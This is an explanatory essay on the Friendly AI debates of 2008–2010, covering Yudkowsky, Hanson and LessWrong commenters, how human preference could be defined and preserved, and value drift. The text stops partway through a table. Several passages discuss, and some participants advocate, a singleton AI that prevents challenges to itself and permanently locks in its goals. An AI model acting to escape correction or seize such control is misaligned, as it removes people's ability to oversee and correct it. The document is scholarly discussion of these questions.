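# Friendly AI as a Carrier of Human Preference, and Whether It Would Replace People

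## What a Friendly AI is and what it would be asked to preserve

A Friendly AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any person, whose goals would be good for human beings. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he used it for superintelligent agents that reliably implement human values. In 2009 and 2010, people argued about the idea at length on LessWrong, a discussion forum Yudkowsky had started. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, held that a Friendly AI's task was to preserve human preference, because humanity would gradually lose it on its own. Some readers took this as a plan to replace humanity with a machine.

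No Friendly AI exists yet. The dispute is about what people should want from one if they could build it, and whether it would bring an end to people or only to a certain kind of risk.

### What "Friendly" meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined "Friendly AI" as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A Friendly AI could lack the human instincts for friendship altogether, as long as it behaved in ways that a person would roughly call friendly. Yudkowsky's examples ranged from a machine that manages a city's traffic to one that acts as the operating system for all the matter in a solar system, and he wanted the same machine to be fit for either job.

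He expected AI to surpass human intelligence and keep improving, perhaps very quickly, since it could rewrite itself, add hardware and run on transistors that switch much faster than neurons fire. A safeguard therefore could not depend on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, so its safety would have to come from its goals.

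A list of rules would not be enough for this, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. On an imaginary planet, the side of the road on which to drive is a violent political issue, with Dexters fighting Sinisters in the legislature, but both parties ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would therefore send cars to whichever side produces fewer crashes, whatever either party demands. Yudkowsky went further and imagined a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that does the right thing even if all its programmers are wrong about what that is. From the beginning, then, a Friendly AI was meant to be guided by something behind what people say they want, and this caused much of the later trouble.

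### Why one system would shape the whole future

The advocates expected a Friendly AI to become a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single agency that can make the world's most important decisions and prevent challenges to itself. A world government could be a singleton, and so could an AI that got far enough ahead of everyone else.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether it would get that far ahead. They argued above all about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very fast, which they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky set out his side in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He thought a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a brain does, so a small team could develop one without the resources of a whole economy. At some stage, he expected, this AI would become able to sustain its own improvement, with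 each gain helping it find the next, until it came near the limits of its hardware.

He held that the argument works equally well whether the climb takes one week or two years. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two years.

A carelessly built AI might accidentally change its own goals while improving itself. Once it was intelligent enough to guarantee that further changes would preserve its goals, it would do so. Whatever goals it had at that point would become permanent and decide the future. A Friendly AI would have this guarantee from the start and would keep its goals through a billion successive self-modifications.

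Commenters found gaps in this. One pointed out that a program may be able to improve only some parts of itself. It might optimize its loops, run a little faster, and then have nothing left to optimize. Hanson remarked that if a two-year climb became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky thought two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard-of. As its title indicates, his list gives his positions but leaves out most of his reasons, so it cannot settle whether one AI would pull so far ahead. It does explain why the stakes looked so high to him, since if one system determines the future, only its goals count in the end.

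Yudkowsky was emphatic that the programmers must not load in their own ideals, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. The AI should derive its goals from what the whole human species would settle on after reflection, a proposal he had named coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Hanson objected that the builders would still be choosing the procedure, and that many people would see the attempt to put the world under it as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie into fair shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the whole pie, even if both are doing what they want. This is a good reply about motive, but it doesn't address Hanson's point about who gets asked beforehand.

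### Nesov's version

By 2009 the discussion had moved to LessWrong. *How to get that Friendly Singularity* described the outlook there as a "tenuous implicit consensus". Phil Goetz, one of the sharpest critics, thought people were agreeing far too much about something they had discussed so little. Nesov, on the other side, was explaining Friendly AI in a series of posts on his blog, Causality Relay. By his own account, he had taken up the subject about a year earlier. Besides Goetz, his opponents included rwallace, a commenter who claimed expertise in compilers, and whpearson, who mostly wanted to know what Nesov meant by "preference". Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel figured in the discussion mainly through remarks that Nesov quoted and attacked.

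Nesov gave his shortest statement of the position in a thread under an anonymous post, *The problem of pseudofriendliness*. The post tries to break Friendly AI into smaller problems, one of which is that a machine may interpret a goal differently from the person who sets it. For example, a machine told to keep islanders from drowning as the sea rises might tie them all to giant stakes above the water. rwallace thought the real difficulty was this one, making machines understand what people want. Nesov disagreed and wrote, "The problem of friendliness is preserving human preference."

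He used "preference" to mean what people would favour on reflection, given unlimited time and computing power, rather than what they now believe they want. A machine that shared people's goals would solve the theoretical problem even if it were no brighter than a cockroach. Understanding people would not be enough, because a machine that understood them perfectly but did not care about them would use their atoms for something else. The builders did not need to understand human preference either, just as a programmer can write a translator that exactly preserves what programs do when converting them from one machine language to another, without knowing what those programs do.

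rwallace made three objections to this. The first was that a cockroach could not share human goals because it lacks the machinery to represent them. The second was that nobody trusts a translator with a complex program before trying it on a series of simpler ones. The third was that preserving human preference over cosmic timescales was a separate and larger problem than what people usually called Friendly AI.

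Whether the last of these holds depends on whether there will be a singleton, one machine with unchanging goals that settles everything. With a singleton, making the machine friendly today and preserving human preference for ever are the same task, because the goals it starts with are permanent. They are different tasks in a world of many systems that people correct and replace over time. Nesov assumed a singleton, while rwallace thought nobody would build one.

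Nesov also expected one, but his reasons depended less on speed than Yudkowsky's did. He gave them in a post called "Friendly AI: a vector for human preference", where "vector" presumably has its biological sense of something that carries a thing from one host to another. He wrote that an agent can cross two thresholds that matter in the long run. The first is autonomy, the point at which it has a prospect of open-ended development and some chance of influencing the whole world. Humanity has passed this point, and small groups of clever people might too if they lived much longer. The second is reflective consistency, the ability to keep one's preference unchanged while modifying oneself or building successors, which humanity lacks. Nesov argued that an autonomous agent without reflective consistency will want to acquire it, or else to build a singleton that has it and shares the agent's preference.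 Sooner or later, then, somebody's preference gets locked in, but it remains open how much of human preference will be left by that time.

The phrase "will want" assumes a lot. rwallace offered himself as a counterexample, saying he had no wish to become reflectively consistent. Nesov replied that whatever rwallace did want was implicitly a statement about all of time, and that a singleton was the most general way to grant it.

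Another commenter thought Friendly AI was about guaranteeing that humans survive and thrive, and asked whether this really implied taking over the universe and forestalling every other possibility. Nesov said it did, but that a singleton forestalls other possibilities no more than the laws of a deterministic world do, and people can have free will in such a world. He thought a Friendly singleton would be better than physical law alone, because if someone would regret a lost possibility strongly enough, the singleton would bring about that possibility or something better. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had pictured something similar, a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it any longer. He called this only his own guess, and thought he had no right to program it in.

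Goetz complained that all this treated Friendly AI as magic, able to accomplish things by definition. Nesov more or less accepted the description. He said that a machine that fails to do these things is not a Friendly AI, and that if no machine can do them, Friendly AI is impossible. He compared the method to compass-and-straightedge geometry in school, where students assume the figure is already drawn, work out what properties it must have, and then try to construct it. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the method's limit, since geometers worked out exactly what squaring the circle would require and then proved that it can't be done. Nesov conceded that the theory had few interesting results and still lacked even a problem statement that wouldn't scare mathematicians away.

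### Three claims that come apart

The position that alarmed the critics contains three separate claims:

- Humanity, left as it is, will lose its preference.
- An AI could keep that preference.
- An AI that kept it would not thereby replace people.

People who accept one of these claims need not accept the others. *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts the loss, partly because people will gradually edit their own brains until they have removed unhappiness and much else. It also doubts that AI would prevent this, since machines with no duty to respect human life and property might defeat those that try to protect humanity. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, think it unlikely that any method can guarantee friendliness, though they look for ways to improve the odds. They thus deny that an AI could be relied on to preserve human preference,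 but leave open what humanity would do without one.

A LessWrong commenter also defended the reverse combination. In an argument about emulating human brains, he agreed with Nesov that a system with a fixed preference was possible but saw no need for it, because he thought humans could guide their own moral progress. A reader who thinks that humanity will manage and that Friendly AI is a fantasy may still agree that such a machine, if it existed, would carry out people's wishes without taking over their lives. Others may accept that human preference would otherwise be lost and that Friendly AI could save it, yet insist that this would leave no room for people, which is the plainest form of the fear of replacement.

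The claim about loss also combines a forecast of what will happen with a judgment that it would be a loss, and one can accept the forecast without accepting the judgment. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) partly supports the forecast. It argues that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, this gives no strong grounds for thinking that the good trend will continue. Goertzel and Hanson expected human values to keep changing but were not much troubled by it. Hanson called it "ok (if not ideal)" for descendants to differ from us as we differ from our ancestors. Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010) criticizes this view. He compared it to calling death desirable because it seems unavoidable, and insisted that a future governed by other values is a real loss by the standard of ours, however gradually it comes about.

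To recommend building a Friendly AI, Nesov needs all three claims and the verdict. A critic can undermine that recommendation by refuting any one of them, but this would not refute the others. For example, proving that a Friendly AI would push people aside would not show that humanity can preserve what it values without help.

### Source, carrier and beneficiary

A will can illustrate the difference between the source, the carrier and the beneficiaries of a person's wishes. A woman leaves her house to her granddaughter and her savings to a lifeboat charity, and names a solicitor as executor. She is the source of the wishes. The solicitor is their carrier because he puts them into effect, even if he cares nothing for lifeboats. The beneficiaries are the granddaughter and the people the lifeboats rescue, because the wishes are about their lives.

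In Nesov's proposal, humanity is the source of the preference and the AI is its carrier. The beneficiaries are whoever lives in the resulting future, perhaps people alive today, their descendants, or others whom human preference would favour. These three terms are not Nesov's, but they make the dispute easier to follow. Critics who spoke of replacement feared that the AI itself would become the beneficiary, or that there would be no beneficiaries at all. Nesov was describing an AI that would carry out human preference on the beneficiaries' behalf.

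Giving the AI the role of carrier does not by itself prove that it will take no other role, since an executor can also be an heir. The comparison with a solicitor also understates the risk from the AI, because a court can remove a bad solicitor, whereas a singleton can by definition prevent challenges to itself. The woman also wrote down and signed her wishes, which humanity has not done. Nesov himself said that people do not know what their preference is and would not recognise it if they saw it.

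## What counts as a human preference

Nesov believed that people do not know what their preference is and would not recognise it, so by "preference" he cannot have meant what people buy or what they tell pollsters. The word covers at least four things, and a smoker can have all of them at once. Every morning he buys a packet of cigarettes, which is a choice. By eleven he craves one, which is a felt want. He tells his friends that he would like to give up, which is his stated preference. His preference on reflection is what he would favour if he knew everything about smoking and about himself, and could think it over for as long as he liked. At present he can only guess whether he would then want to stop or would decide that the pleasure is worth the risk.

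### Choices, wants and words

Choices have the advantage of being observable. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preferences entirely in terms of choice, with no mention of mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists have largely not followed him that far, and the dominant view now seems to be that a preference is a mental comparison that ranks one thing above another. But choices also depend on beliefs and plans. A man who takes a crate of bricks rather than a load of wood may want to build a shelter, or he may wrongly believe that bricks burn. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point about someone who keeps paying for taxis that bring him back to where he started. He may be irrational about places, or he may just like taxis, and the rides alone don't show which.

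Choices therefore work better as evidence of a preference than as its definition. The AI researcher Stuart Russell treats them as evidence in his proposal for machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from human behaviour. These preferences cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, so they extend well beyond the choices the person has made.

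Felt wants, such as hunger, craving and fear, make a worse target for a powerful AI because it could satisfy all of them while taking away nearly everything people had hoped for. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider a machine whose goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. They think it could probably do better by rewiring people to feel completely satisfied while lying quietly on the ground than by building a world that caters to their current desires.

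The remaining evidence is what people say they prefer. Muehlhauser and Helm cite an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who showed men two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and asked which was more attractive. The experimenters then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap it for the other one. Very few of the men noticed. Those who missed the swap readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One might say he liked her smile, for example, when he had originally picked a solemn woman. The experiment shows that someone can sincerely give reasons for a preference he never had. It doesn't show that people are equally confused about their marriages or their politics, because a quick judgment about two strangers is very different from a view about how to live.

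People also have wishes about their own wishes. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who wants cake and would like to stop wanting it. The second wish is not necessarily her real preference, because she may be mistaken about it too. A smoker who says he would prefer not to want cigarettes may only believe that this is the proper thing to say.

### Nesov's test for sharing a preference

Nesov compared preference on reflection to the meaning of a computer program. A program's code determines what it will do, but there may be no way to work this out from the code in a finite time. For instance, a short program can search through the whole numbers for one with a certain property and stop when it finds one. Whether the search ever stops is a definite fact, even if no mathematician can establish it. Nesov thought there are likewise facts about a person's preferences that the person could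 never finish working out. He didn't expect even a Friendly AI to get all the answers, but human preference would still be the standard by which its imperfect answers were true or false.

He thought that to build such an AI, it was enough to say when two agents have the same preference, without saying what that preference is. Roughly, two agents share a preference if they agree, on reflection, about what should be done in every state of knowledge. Let J(X, s) be what agent X would conclude, after unlimited reflection, that an agent in state s should do or think. Then A and B have the same preference if J(A, s) = J(B, s) for every s.

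whpearson, who was trying to pin the idea down, found a reading on which it is useless. Take a person and a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Nesov had said that everything an agent is, as a mind, belongs to its state of knowledge. But if the person were in exactly the paperclipper's state, he would want paperclips, and a paperclipper in exactly his state would want what he wants. It then seems that all agents share one preference. Nesov replied that the person and the paperclipper disagree about what the paperclipper should do in the paperclipper's own state. The formula needs two slots for this reason. X is the judge and s is the situation the judge considers, and the judge keeps his own standards while considering it. Nesov admitted that the technical statement still needed work.

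The test is also limited because it shows whether a preference has been copied correctly, but not what the preference is. An exact duplicate of a person passes automatically, whatever that person prefers. This is enough for a builder who only wants to transfer a preference from people to a machine. It is less help to anyone who doubts that people have a definite preference to transfer, since two equally muddled agents could also pass.

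whpearson had another objection, which concerned ontology, the kinds of things a mind supposes the world to contain. He asked whether a religious believer with a fixed preference could change his mind about the existence of souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. If not, a fixed preference would be a bad thing to have. More generally, he doubted that a preference can stay fixed while a person's picture of the world changes, and changing that picture has served humanity well.

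Nesov believed that his test solved this problem because it refers only to states of knowledge, not to the world itself. The believer can have a single preference under which he should look after his soul while he has good reason to think he has one, and do something else if he learns otherwise. His plans can then change without his preference changing, much as a fixed rule for chess openings can prescribe different moves against different opponents.

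This answers the charge of rigidity but leaves open what the "something else" is. Suppose a woman wants above all to save her neighbours' souls, and discovers that souls do not exist. She might come to care about her neighbours' happiness or honesty, or lose interest in them. Nesov's account requires that she would settle on one of these after unlimited reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm are more cautious about a similar case. They write that if Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, the two men's desires "may converge to some degree".

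### Formal and verbalized preference

Nesov drew the distinction between stated and reflective preference most sharply in another thread, under a post about the human wish for status. He called the two "verbalized" and "formal" preference, and insisted that they have almost nothing in common. Verbalized preference is about familiar categories. People can say whether they like crowded trains because they know what trains and crowds are, but they have nothing to say about an arrangement of atoms unlike anything in human experience. Formal preference ranks every possible arrangement of matter, including those nobody has words for.

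Nesov compared moral rules to a map and formal preference to the territory. People have moral intuitions about particular situations and sum them up in rough rules, such as that one should keep promises. These rules describe what the machinery in the brain produces. In his view, they don't determine formal preference, just as Newton's laws, as printed in a textbook, don't determine how planets move.

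Other commenters thought he had pulled the two too far apart. One argued that the gap must have limits, because a person who diverged too much from what he is today would effectively be dead. Another pointed out that astronomy doesn't affect a planet, but what someone says he values comes partly from the same brain that fixes his formal preference, and saying it may change that brain and so the preference. Nesov replied by comparing preference to a computer file. "The program written in this file this morning" refers to something definite, and renaming, editing or deleting the file in the afternoon doesn't change what it contained in the morning. A person's preference can likewise be definite at a given time, whatever caused it and whatever happens to it later. This is a sound answer to the worry about causes, but it requires choosing the earlier preference over the later one, and that choice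 can matter a great deal for a person whose outlook changes.

The comparison with physics is weaker in another respect. Astronomers can check Newton's laws against the measured positions of planets, which don't depend on anyone's opinion about gravity. A theory of formal preference can be checked only against intuitions, which Nesov himself thought too fuzzy and limited. He hoped that such a theory would eventually replace them with something better, as laboratories replaced naked-eye observation, but he had no replacement to offer.

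He also thought that listing what people value would not help anyone build a Friendly AI, just as his translator of programs didn't need to know what the programs do. A commenter answered that someone who wants to copy a program but doesn't yet know what an algorithm is, or which part of the thing in front of him is the computer, had better study it first. Nesov agreed that one would need to study how computers work in general, but not how to change the background colour in a word processor. For a mind, this would mean studying neurons rather than beliefs. Both sides admitted that nobody yet knew what kind of thing a preference is, so they were closer here than they sounded.

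### A preference that goes round in a circle

Reflection would have to deal with the contradictions that sometimes exist among a person's preferences. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever she has, she would rather have one of the others. Dropping any one of the three preferences would make her ranking consistent.

| Preference dropped | Ranking that remains | Best option |
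|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | B |
| B over C | C, A, B | C |
| C over A | A, B, C | A |

Each repair gives a different winner. A rule to change as little as possible doesn't help, because every repair in the table drops exactly one preference. A rule to drop the weakest preference might help, if somebody could measure how strong each one is. Without such a rule, her original three preferences don't determine which option she "really" likes best, and the choice of rule partly decides the answer.

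The "money pump" argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, is meant to show that circular preferences are a problem. A stamp collector who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B pays ten cents to swap A for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this assumes that she will always think the next swap worth some money, whatever she has already paid. Even if the argument works, it only gives her a reason to change one of her preferences, without showing which one.

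Sometimes, though, more information would dissolve the circle. The encyclopedia has an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box A to box B because its red ball is nicer, B to C because of the green ball, and C to A because of the blue. In each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive. Now suppose that she notices large differences in attractiveness but misses small ones, and that the balls in fact deserve these marks:

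| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

If she can see only differences of two marks, she will have exactly the circular preferences described. With sharper eyes she would find that the boxes tie. If she cared twice as much about red, the totals would be five for A, three for B and four for C, and she would rank them A, C, B. This ranking isn't in the earlier table because it overturns two of her original preferences. So besides trimming an inconsistent set of choices, reflection may reveal that the choices came from poor eyesight, which is how Nesov thought about most human inconsistency.

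In a separate exchange, a LessWrong commenter put the problem to Nesov in general terms. The commenter argued that real human preferences form an incomplete network of comparisons with loops in it, and that any method of turning them into a complete ranking must destroy some of them. He saw no sign that any one method was right. Nesov answered that the commenter was mistaking noise for signal. People make errors and know it, he said, and nobody wants their own errors to count as correct by definition. A question about preference has a correct answer, which may differ from the answer a person gives. He added that the strategies an AI would need to compare are far too large for a human to understand, so nobody could put the real questions to a person.

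The commenter replied that Nesov still needed some way, at least in principle, to tell the signal from the noise, and asked whether he also believed in an ideal market price that real trading merely blurs. Nesov said he didn't understand markets well enough to judge the comparison and wasn't proposing a solution. I think the commenter had the stronger argument.

Inconsistent answers may still reflect a real preference, but calling some of them noise assumes a standard for what counts as a real preference, which is what was in question.

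Nesov also remarked that one could build a machine that maximizes a single measure of value and behaves exactly like a given person. This is true but proves little, because one can always construct such a measure by assigning 1 to whatever the person would do and 0 to everything else. A machine that maximizes this measure would also reproduce the person's errors.

Philosophers also disagree about whether every pattern of this kind is a fault. José Luis Bermúdez has defended what he calls quasi-cyclical preferences, in which a person ranks the same option above an alternative under one description and below it under another. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, examines whether a rational person could have them. If so, a method that removed all such patterns would remove part of the person's outlook as well as mistakes.

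### Whether people have a complete preference at all

rwallace denied that any human being has a precise preference that ranks all possible states of the world. People's choices run in circles, he said, and they observe ethical constraints, so that they care how a result comes about as well as what it is. They also change their preferences in response to experience, argument and social pressure, and go out of their way to find experiences that will change them.

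The point about constraints is the easiest for Nesov to answer. A preference can rank whole histories instead of end results, so it can rank earning a fortune differently from stealing the same fortune. When rwallace said he would not want a genie that kept people alive against their will, Nesov answered that a Friendly AI could handle such conditions, and that only rwallace had imagined a genie without them.

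Nesov asked whether inconsistency and change were good. If rwallace thinks it is good for people to revise their views, that judgment is itself part of his preference, and a machine that shared the preference would respect it. A LessWrong commenter added that an argument can change someone's mind the way a proof does, by helping them work out something they already wanted to know. That is plausible for arguments but less so for experience and social pressure. A man who moves to the country and comes to love it may have discovered an old preference or acquired a new one, and he could well have come to love the city if he had moved there.

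The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which a ranking can be incomplete. There may be one correct way to fill the gap, which the person would find with more knowledge or thought. There may be several, with no basis for choosing between them. Or there may be none, because the person can't compare the alternatives, as when someone cannot say whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Nesov's account works for the first kind of gap. In the other two cases, a machine that had to act would have to choose an answer that did not come from human preference.

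It is also unclear whose preference a Friendly AI would carry. Goetz asked Nesov and his allies whether they really believed they had the same goals as all other humans and differed from them only in intelligence. He complained that people on LessWrong routinely promised that a Friendly AI would satisfy "your" desires, although one person's desires often conflict with another's. Even if each person had a complete ranking, somebody would still have to combine billions of rankings, which raises the problem of repair again on a larger scale.

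### A definition or a tautology

Goetz's main complaint was that Nesov had not defined human preference. Goetz wrote that describing it as whatever a human being prefers on reflection was a tautology. Nesov replied that sane definitions usually are tautologies. He said he could only point to human preference through ordinary notions like "prefer" and "on reflection", and that nobody could demand a mathematical definition at the start because producing one was the aim of the research.

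This is a fair defence of using a term before one has a theory of it. Chemists talked about acids long before they knew what made them acidic, but they had bottles of acid and could find out that an early theory was wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related difficulty for views on which ethical truth is whatever an inquiry into ethics would end with. In an ordinary inquiry, the investigator has something to get right. He suspects that an inquiry is too unconstrained if its endpoint itself makes the answer true.

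Goetz also doubted that reflection has an endpoint. Nesov had called human preference the specification "at the top of meta", above every other consideration about how people should develop. Goetz answered that he didn't think there was such a top, "and if there is, there's nothing human about it." How far people should examine their own judgments depends on the benefits, the drawbacks and how certain they are, and they weigh these using the values that the procedure is supposed to deliver. Someone who prizes loyalty may stop reflecting sooner than someone who prizes consistency, and neither can appeal to a neutral rule about when to stop. One blogger has said that if every set of moral axioms led somewhere terrible when extended to infinity, he would refuse to extend them. A procedure that extended his views anyway would override his view about when to stop.

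Nesov could reply that this refusal is also a preference, and that a correct account would include it. But then, until somebody specifies the process of reflection, the definition fits any outcome, including one in which people decline to have their preferences idealized.

### Ideal advisors

Muehlhauser and Helm place Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in a family of "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, which moral philosophers had been developing for decades. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. For Peter Railton, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. Railton imagines a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. If fully informed, he would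 want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

Michael Smith explains why the ideal self should give advice rather than set an example. In his example, a man is furious after losing badly at squash. A perfectly rational version of him would shake his opponent's hand. But if the real man approaches his opponent, he may hit him with the racket, so the rational version would advise him to leave the court. Smith also expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires, which would make it much easier to combine the preferences of all humanity.

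Brandt and Railton were largely concerned with what is good for a particular person, while Nesov's preference covers everything the person would favour, including things that do him no good, such as the survival of a forest long after he is dead. But both kinds of theory depend on an idealized judge, so they face many of the same objections.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single advisor could be informed in the right way. To compare two lives properly, the advisor must know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on not knowing about others, such as the life of someone who grew up in a closed community and never imagined leaving it. An advisor who remembers every kind of life can't experience that one as the person living it does. Nesov can partly avoid this problem, since his standard does not require one person to live through everything. But he still has to explain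 how to combine the results of incompatible points of view into a single ranking.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information might change someone so thoroughly that the real person has no reason to trust the result. The problem is easy to see in Nesov's version, because he attributed preferences even to mice. A mouse that had thought without limit about what it wants would hardly be a mouse, and its conclusions might have little to do with what the original mouse wanted. Nesov could answer that reflection works out what the present creature's standard implies, rather than replacing the creature with a wiser one. That answer works only if the present creature already has a standard definite enough to have such implications.

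In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies the ideal conditions. People who want to know the time look for a working clock because it is more likely to match the actual time. Idealizing makes sense there because the time doesn't depend on the clock. But if value consists in what people would want under certain conditions, there is no independent fact for better conditions to help them track, and it becomes unclear why those conditions matter more than others. A recent LessWrong comment makes the same point against coherent extrapolated volition, objecting that treating it as the ground of ethics gives special status to deliberation and consistency, which are only two of the things people happen to find good.

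A discovery about the brain might supply the independent fact. Muehlhauser and Helm report evidence that several brain systems assign value to actions. One repeats whatever has worked before, while another uses a model of the world to pursue goals. They suggest that the goal-directed system may contain something like a hidden, consistent measure of value, which habit prevents people from expressing in their choices. If researchers found it, Nesov's distinction between signal and noise would have a physical basis. But Muehlhauser and Helm offer this only as a possibility, and they favor the goal-directed system because people would endorse it on reflection. Even if brain research identified both systems, people would still have to reflect to decide which one to follow.

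### Two sets of goals in one head

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, designed a hard case of this kind in 2009. His "master-slave model" is a simple imaginary agent with two parts. The master stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The slave stands for the conscious mind and alone controls what the agent does and says. The master steers the slave by giving it pleasure and pain, and by changing what the slave values as an end in itself.

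For example, the master may make the slave fall in love with number theory because a brilliant mathematician gains status. Years later, when politics offers more status, the master replaces this love with a passion for public causes. The slave notices only that mathematics has begun to seem pointless, and can honestly say that it never cared about status. Wei Dai had in mind people such as Bertrand Russell, who largely gave up their earlier interests for political or social causes later in life.

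Wei Dai asked whose preferences a machine should extract from this agent, the master's or the slave's. If master and slave form one agent, the master's goals seem to be the real ones, and the slave's interest in number theory is just a means to them. But the slave is the conscious part, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The slave's goals also change with circumstances, so a machine that copied them today might devote the future to mathematics, while one that copied them ten years later might devote it to reform. A compromise between master and slave would avoid both extremes, but he saw no clear reason to choose any particular one.

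More information doesn't settle which desires count as a person's preferences. A slave that learned about the master might be disgusted and disown its craving for status, or it might decide that its interest in mathematics had been a pretence. One LessWrong writer compared unconscious desires to wildfires, which foresters sometimes let burn to prevent worse ones, not out of fairness to the fires. On this view, people should manage their unconscious drives but owe them nothing. The conscious part can reasonably take this attitude, but it is also the part judging whose desires count.

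Wei Dai's model is a caricature, and he said it left things out. Real minds probably don't divide so neatly, and a better version would also let the master interfere with the slave's beliefs. But he only needed to show that an agent with some recognisably human features can lack a single obvious preference. Nesov defines preference as what "you" would want on reflection, and for this agent that depends on which part does the reflecting.

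### Preferences or agreed standards

The dispute has since moved from LessWrong into academic work on AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize what they call the "preferentist" approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and tries to make AI systems satisfy them. They argue that a preference ranking leaves out much of what values mean to people. Two women may both rank visiting a sick father above staying home, one out of love and the other out of duty. Some values may also not be measurable on a common scale, and the paper draws on arguments that a rational agent need not act as though it were maximizing a single measure.

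Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Different systems could then serve different purposes, and no one would first have to discover what humanity would want after unlimited thought.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Nesov. He never identified preference with the choices or ratings that engineers collect, and his definition already includes negotiated standards if people would favour them on reflection. The objection about incommensurable values does apply, because he needs reflection to produce an answer wherever the machine has to act. Negotiated standards also presuppose that people can renegotiate an agreement that turns out badly, whereas Nesov expected a singleton with permanent goals. Under a singleton, any gap in human preference would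 have to be filled once, by whatever rule its builders had chosen.

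## Would humanity as it is lose its own preferences?

Nesov argued most fully that humanity would lose its preference in a LessWrong thread about whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technique that would scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. His opponent was the commenter who trusted humans to guide their own moral progress. He favoured research on emulation over research on Friendly AI, though he admitted that nobody could prove the result would be friendly. Nesov disagreed, and his reasons come to four premises:

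1. A preference contains a great deal of detail.
2. Losing even a fairly small part of that detail would be very bad.
3. Human preference keeps shifting, and nothing pulls it back.
4. People whose preference has shifted have no reason to restore the old one, because they no longer prefer it.

If all four are true, people today should expect the far future to be worth very little by their own standards, even if no single change looks alarming. The drift would end only when some later generation locked in the preference it had by then, so people today could at best hope that this happens early, while that preference is still similar to theirs.

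### What a small loss would cost

Human preference seems detailed. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* lists dozens of things found in cultures all over the world, including jokes, cooking, gossip, mourning, hospitality and music, and people are particular about each of them.

Whether a small loss of human preference would be a disaster depends on how its details are connected. A password with one character missing is useless, but a library that has lost a shelf is still a good library. Human preference probably has parts of both kinds.

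Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes an imaginary future that illustrates the password case. Emulated people begin to hire programs to do their arithmetic, speak for them and make their personal decisions. Those who prefer to do these things themselves, much as some people grow their own vegetables, gradually lose out in the market. The eventual society may be richer and more complex than any today, yet contain nobody who is conscious. It has lost only consciousness, but everything else was valuable because of it. In Bostrom's second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no time for love, games or friendship, which he considers a terrible impoverishment. Losing only a taste for opera would be much less disappointing.

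Nesov's argument therefore requires drift to change a detail of human preference that the others depend on. Given enough time, uncorrected drift probably would. But if such details exist, his remedy is also riskier, because a Friendly AI that copied human preference with one of them missing would make the omission permanent.

### Why correction matters more than speed

The argument depends mostly on the premise about correction, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each generation's preference differs from the last by a shift of size s in a random direction, unrelated to any earlier shift. A shift is as likely to point back towards the start as away from it, so the squared distance from the start grows by s² per generation on average. After n generations it averages ns², so the typical distance is s√n, which is 10s after 100 generations and 100s after 10,000.

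Suppose each step also removes a tenth of the accumulated deviation. The new deviation is then 0.9 times the old one plus a new shift, so an average squared distance of V becomes 0.81V + s². The average squared distance levels off at V = s²/0.19, which is a typical distance of about 2.3s.

| Steps | Typical distance without correction | Typical distance if each step removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
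| 1 | s | s |
| 10 | 3.2s | 2.2s |
| 100 | 10s | 2.3s |
| 10,000 | 100s | 2.3s |

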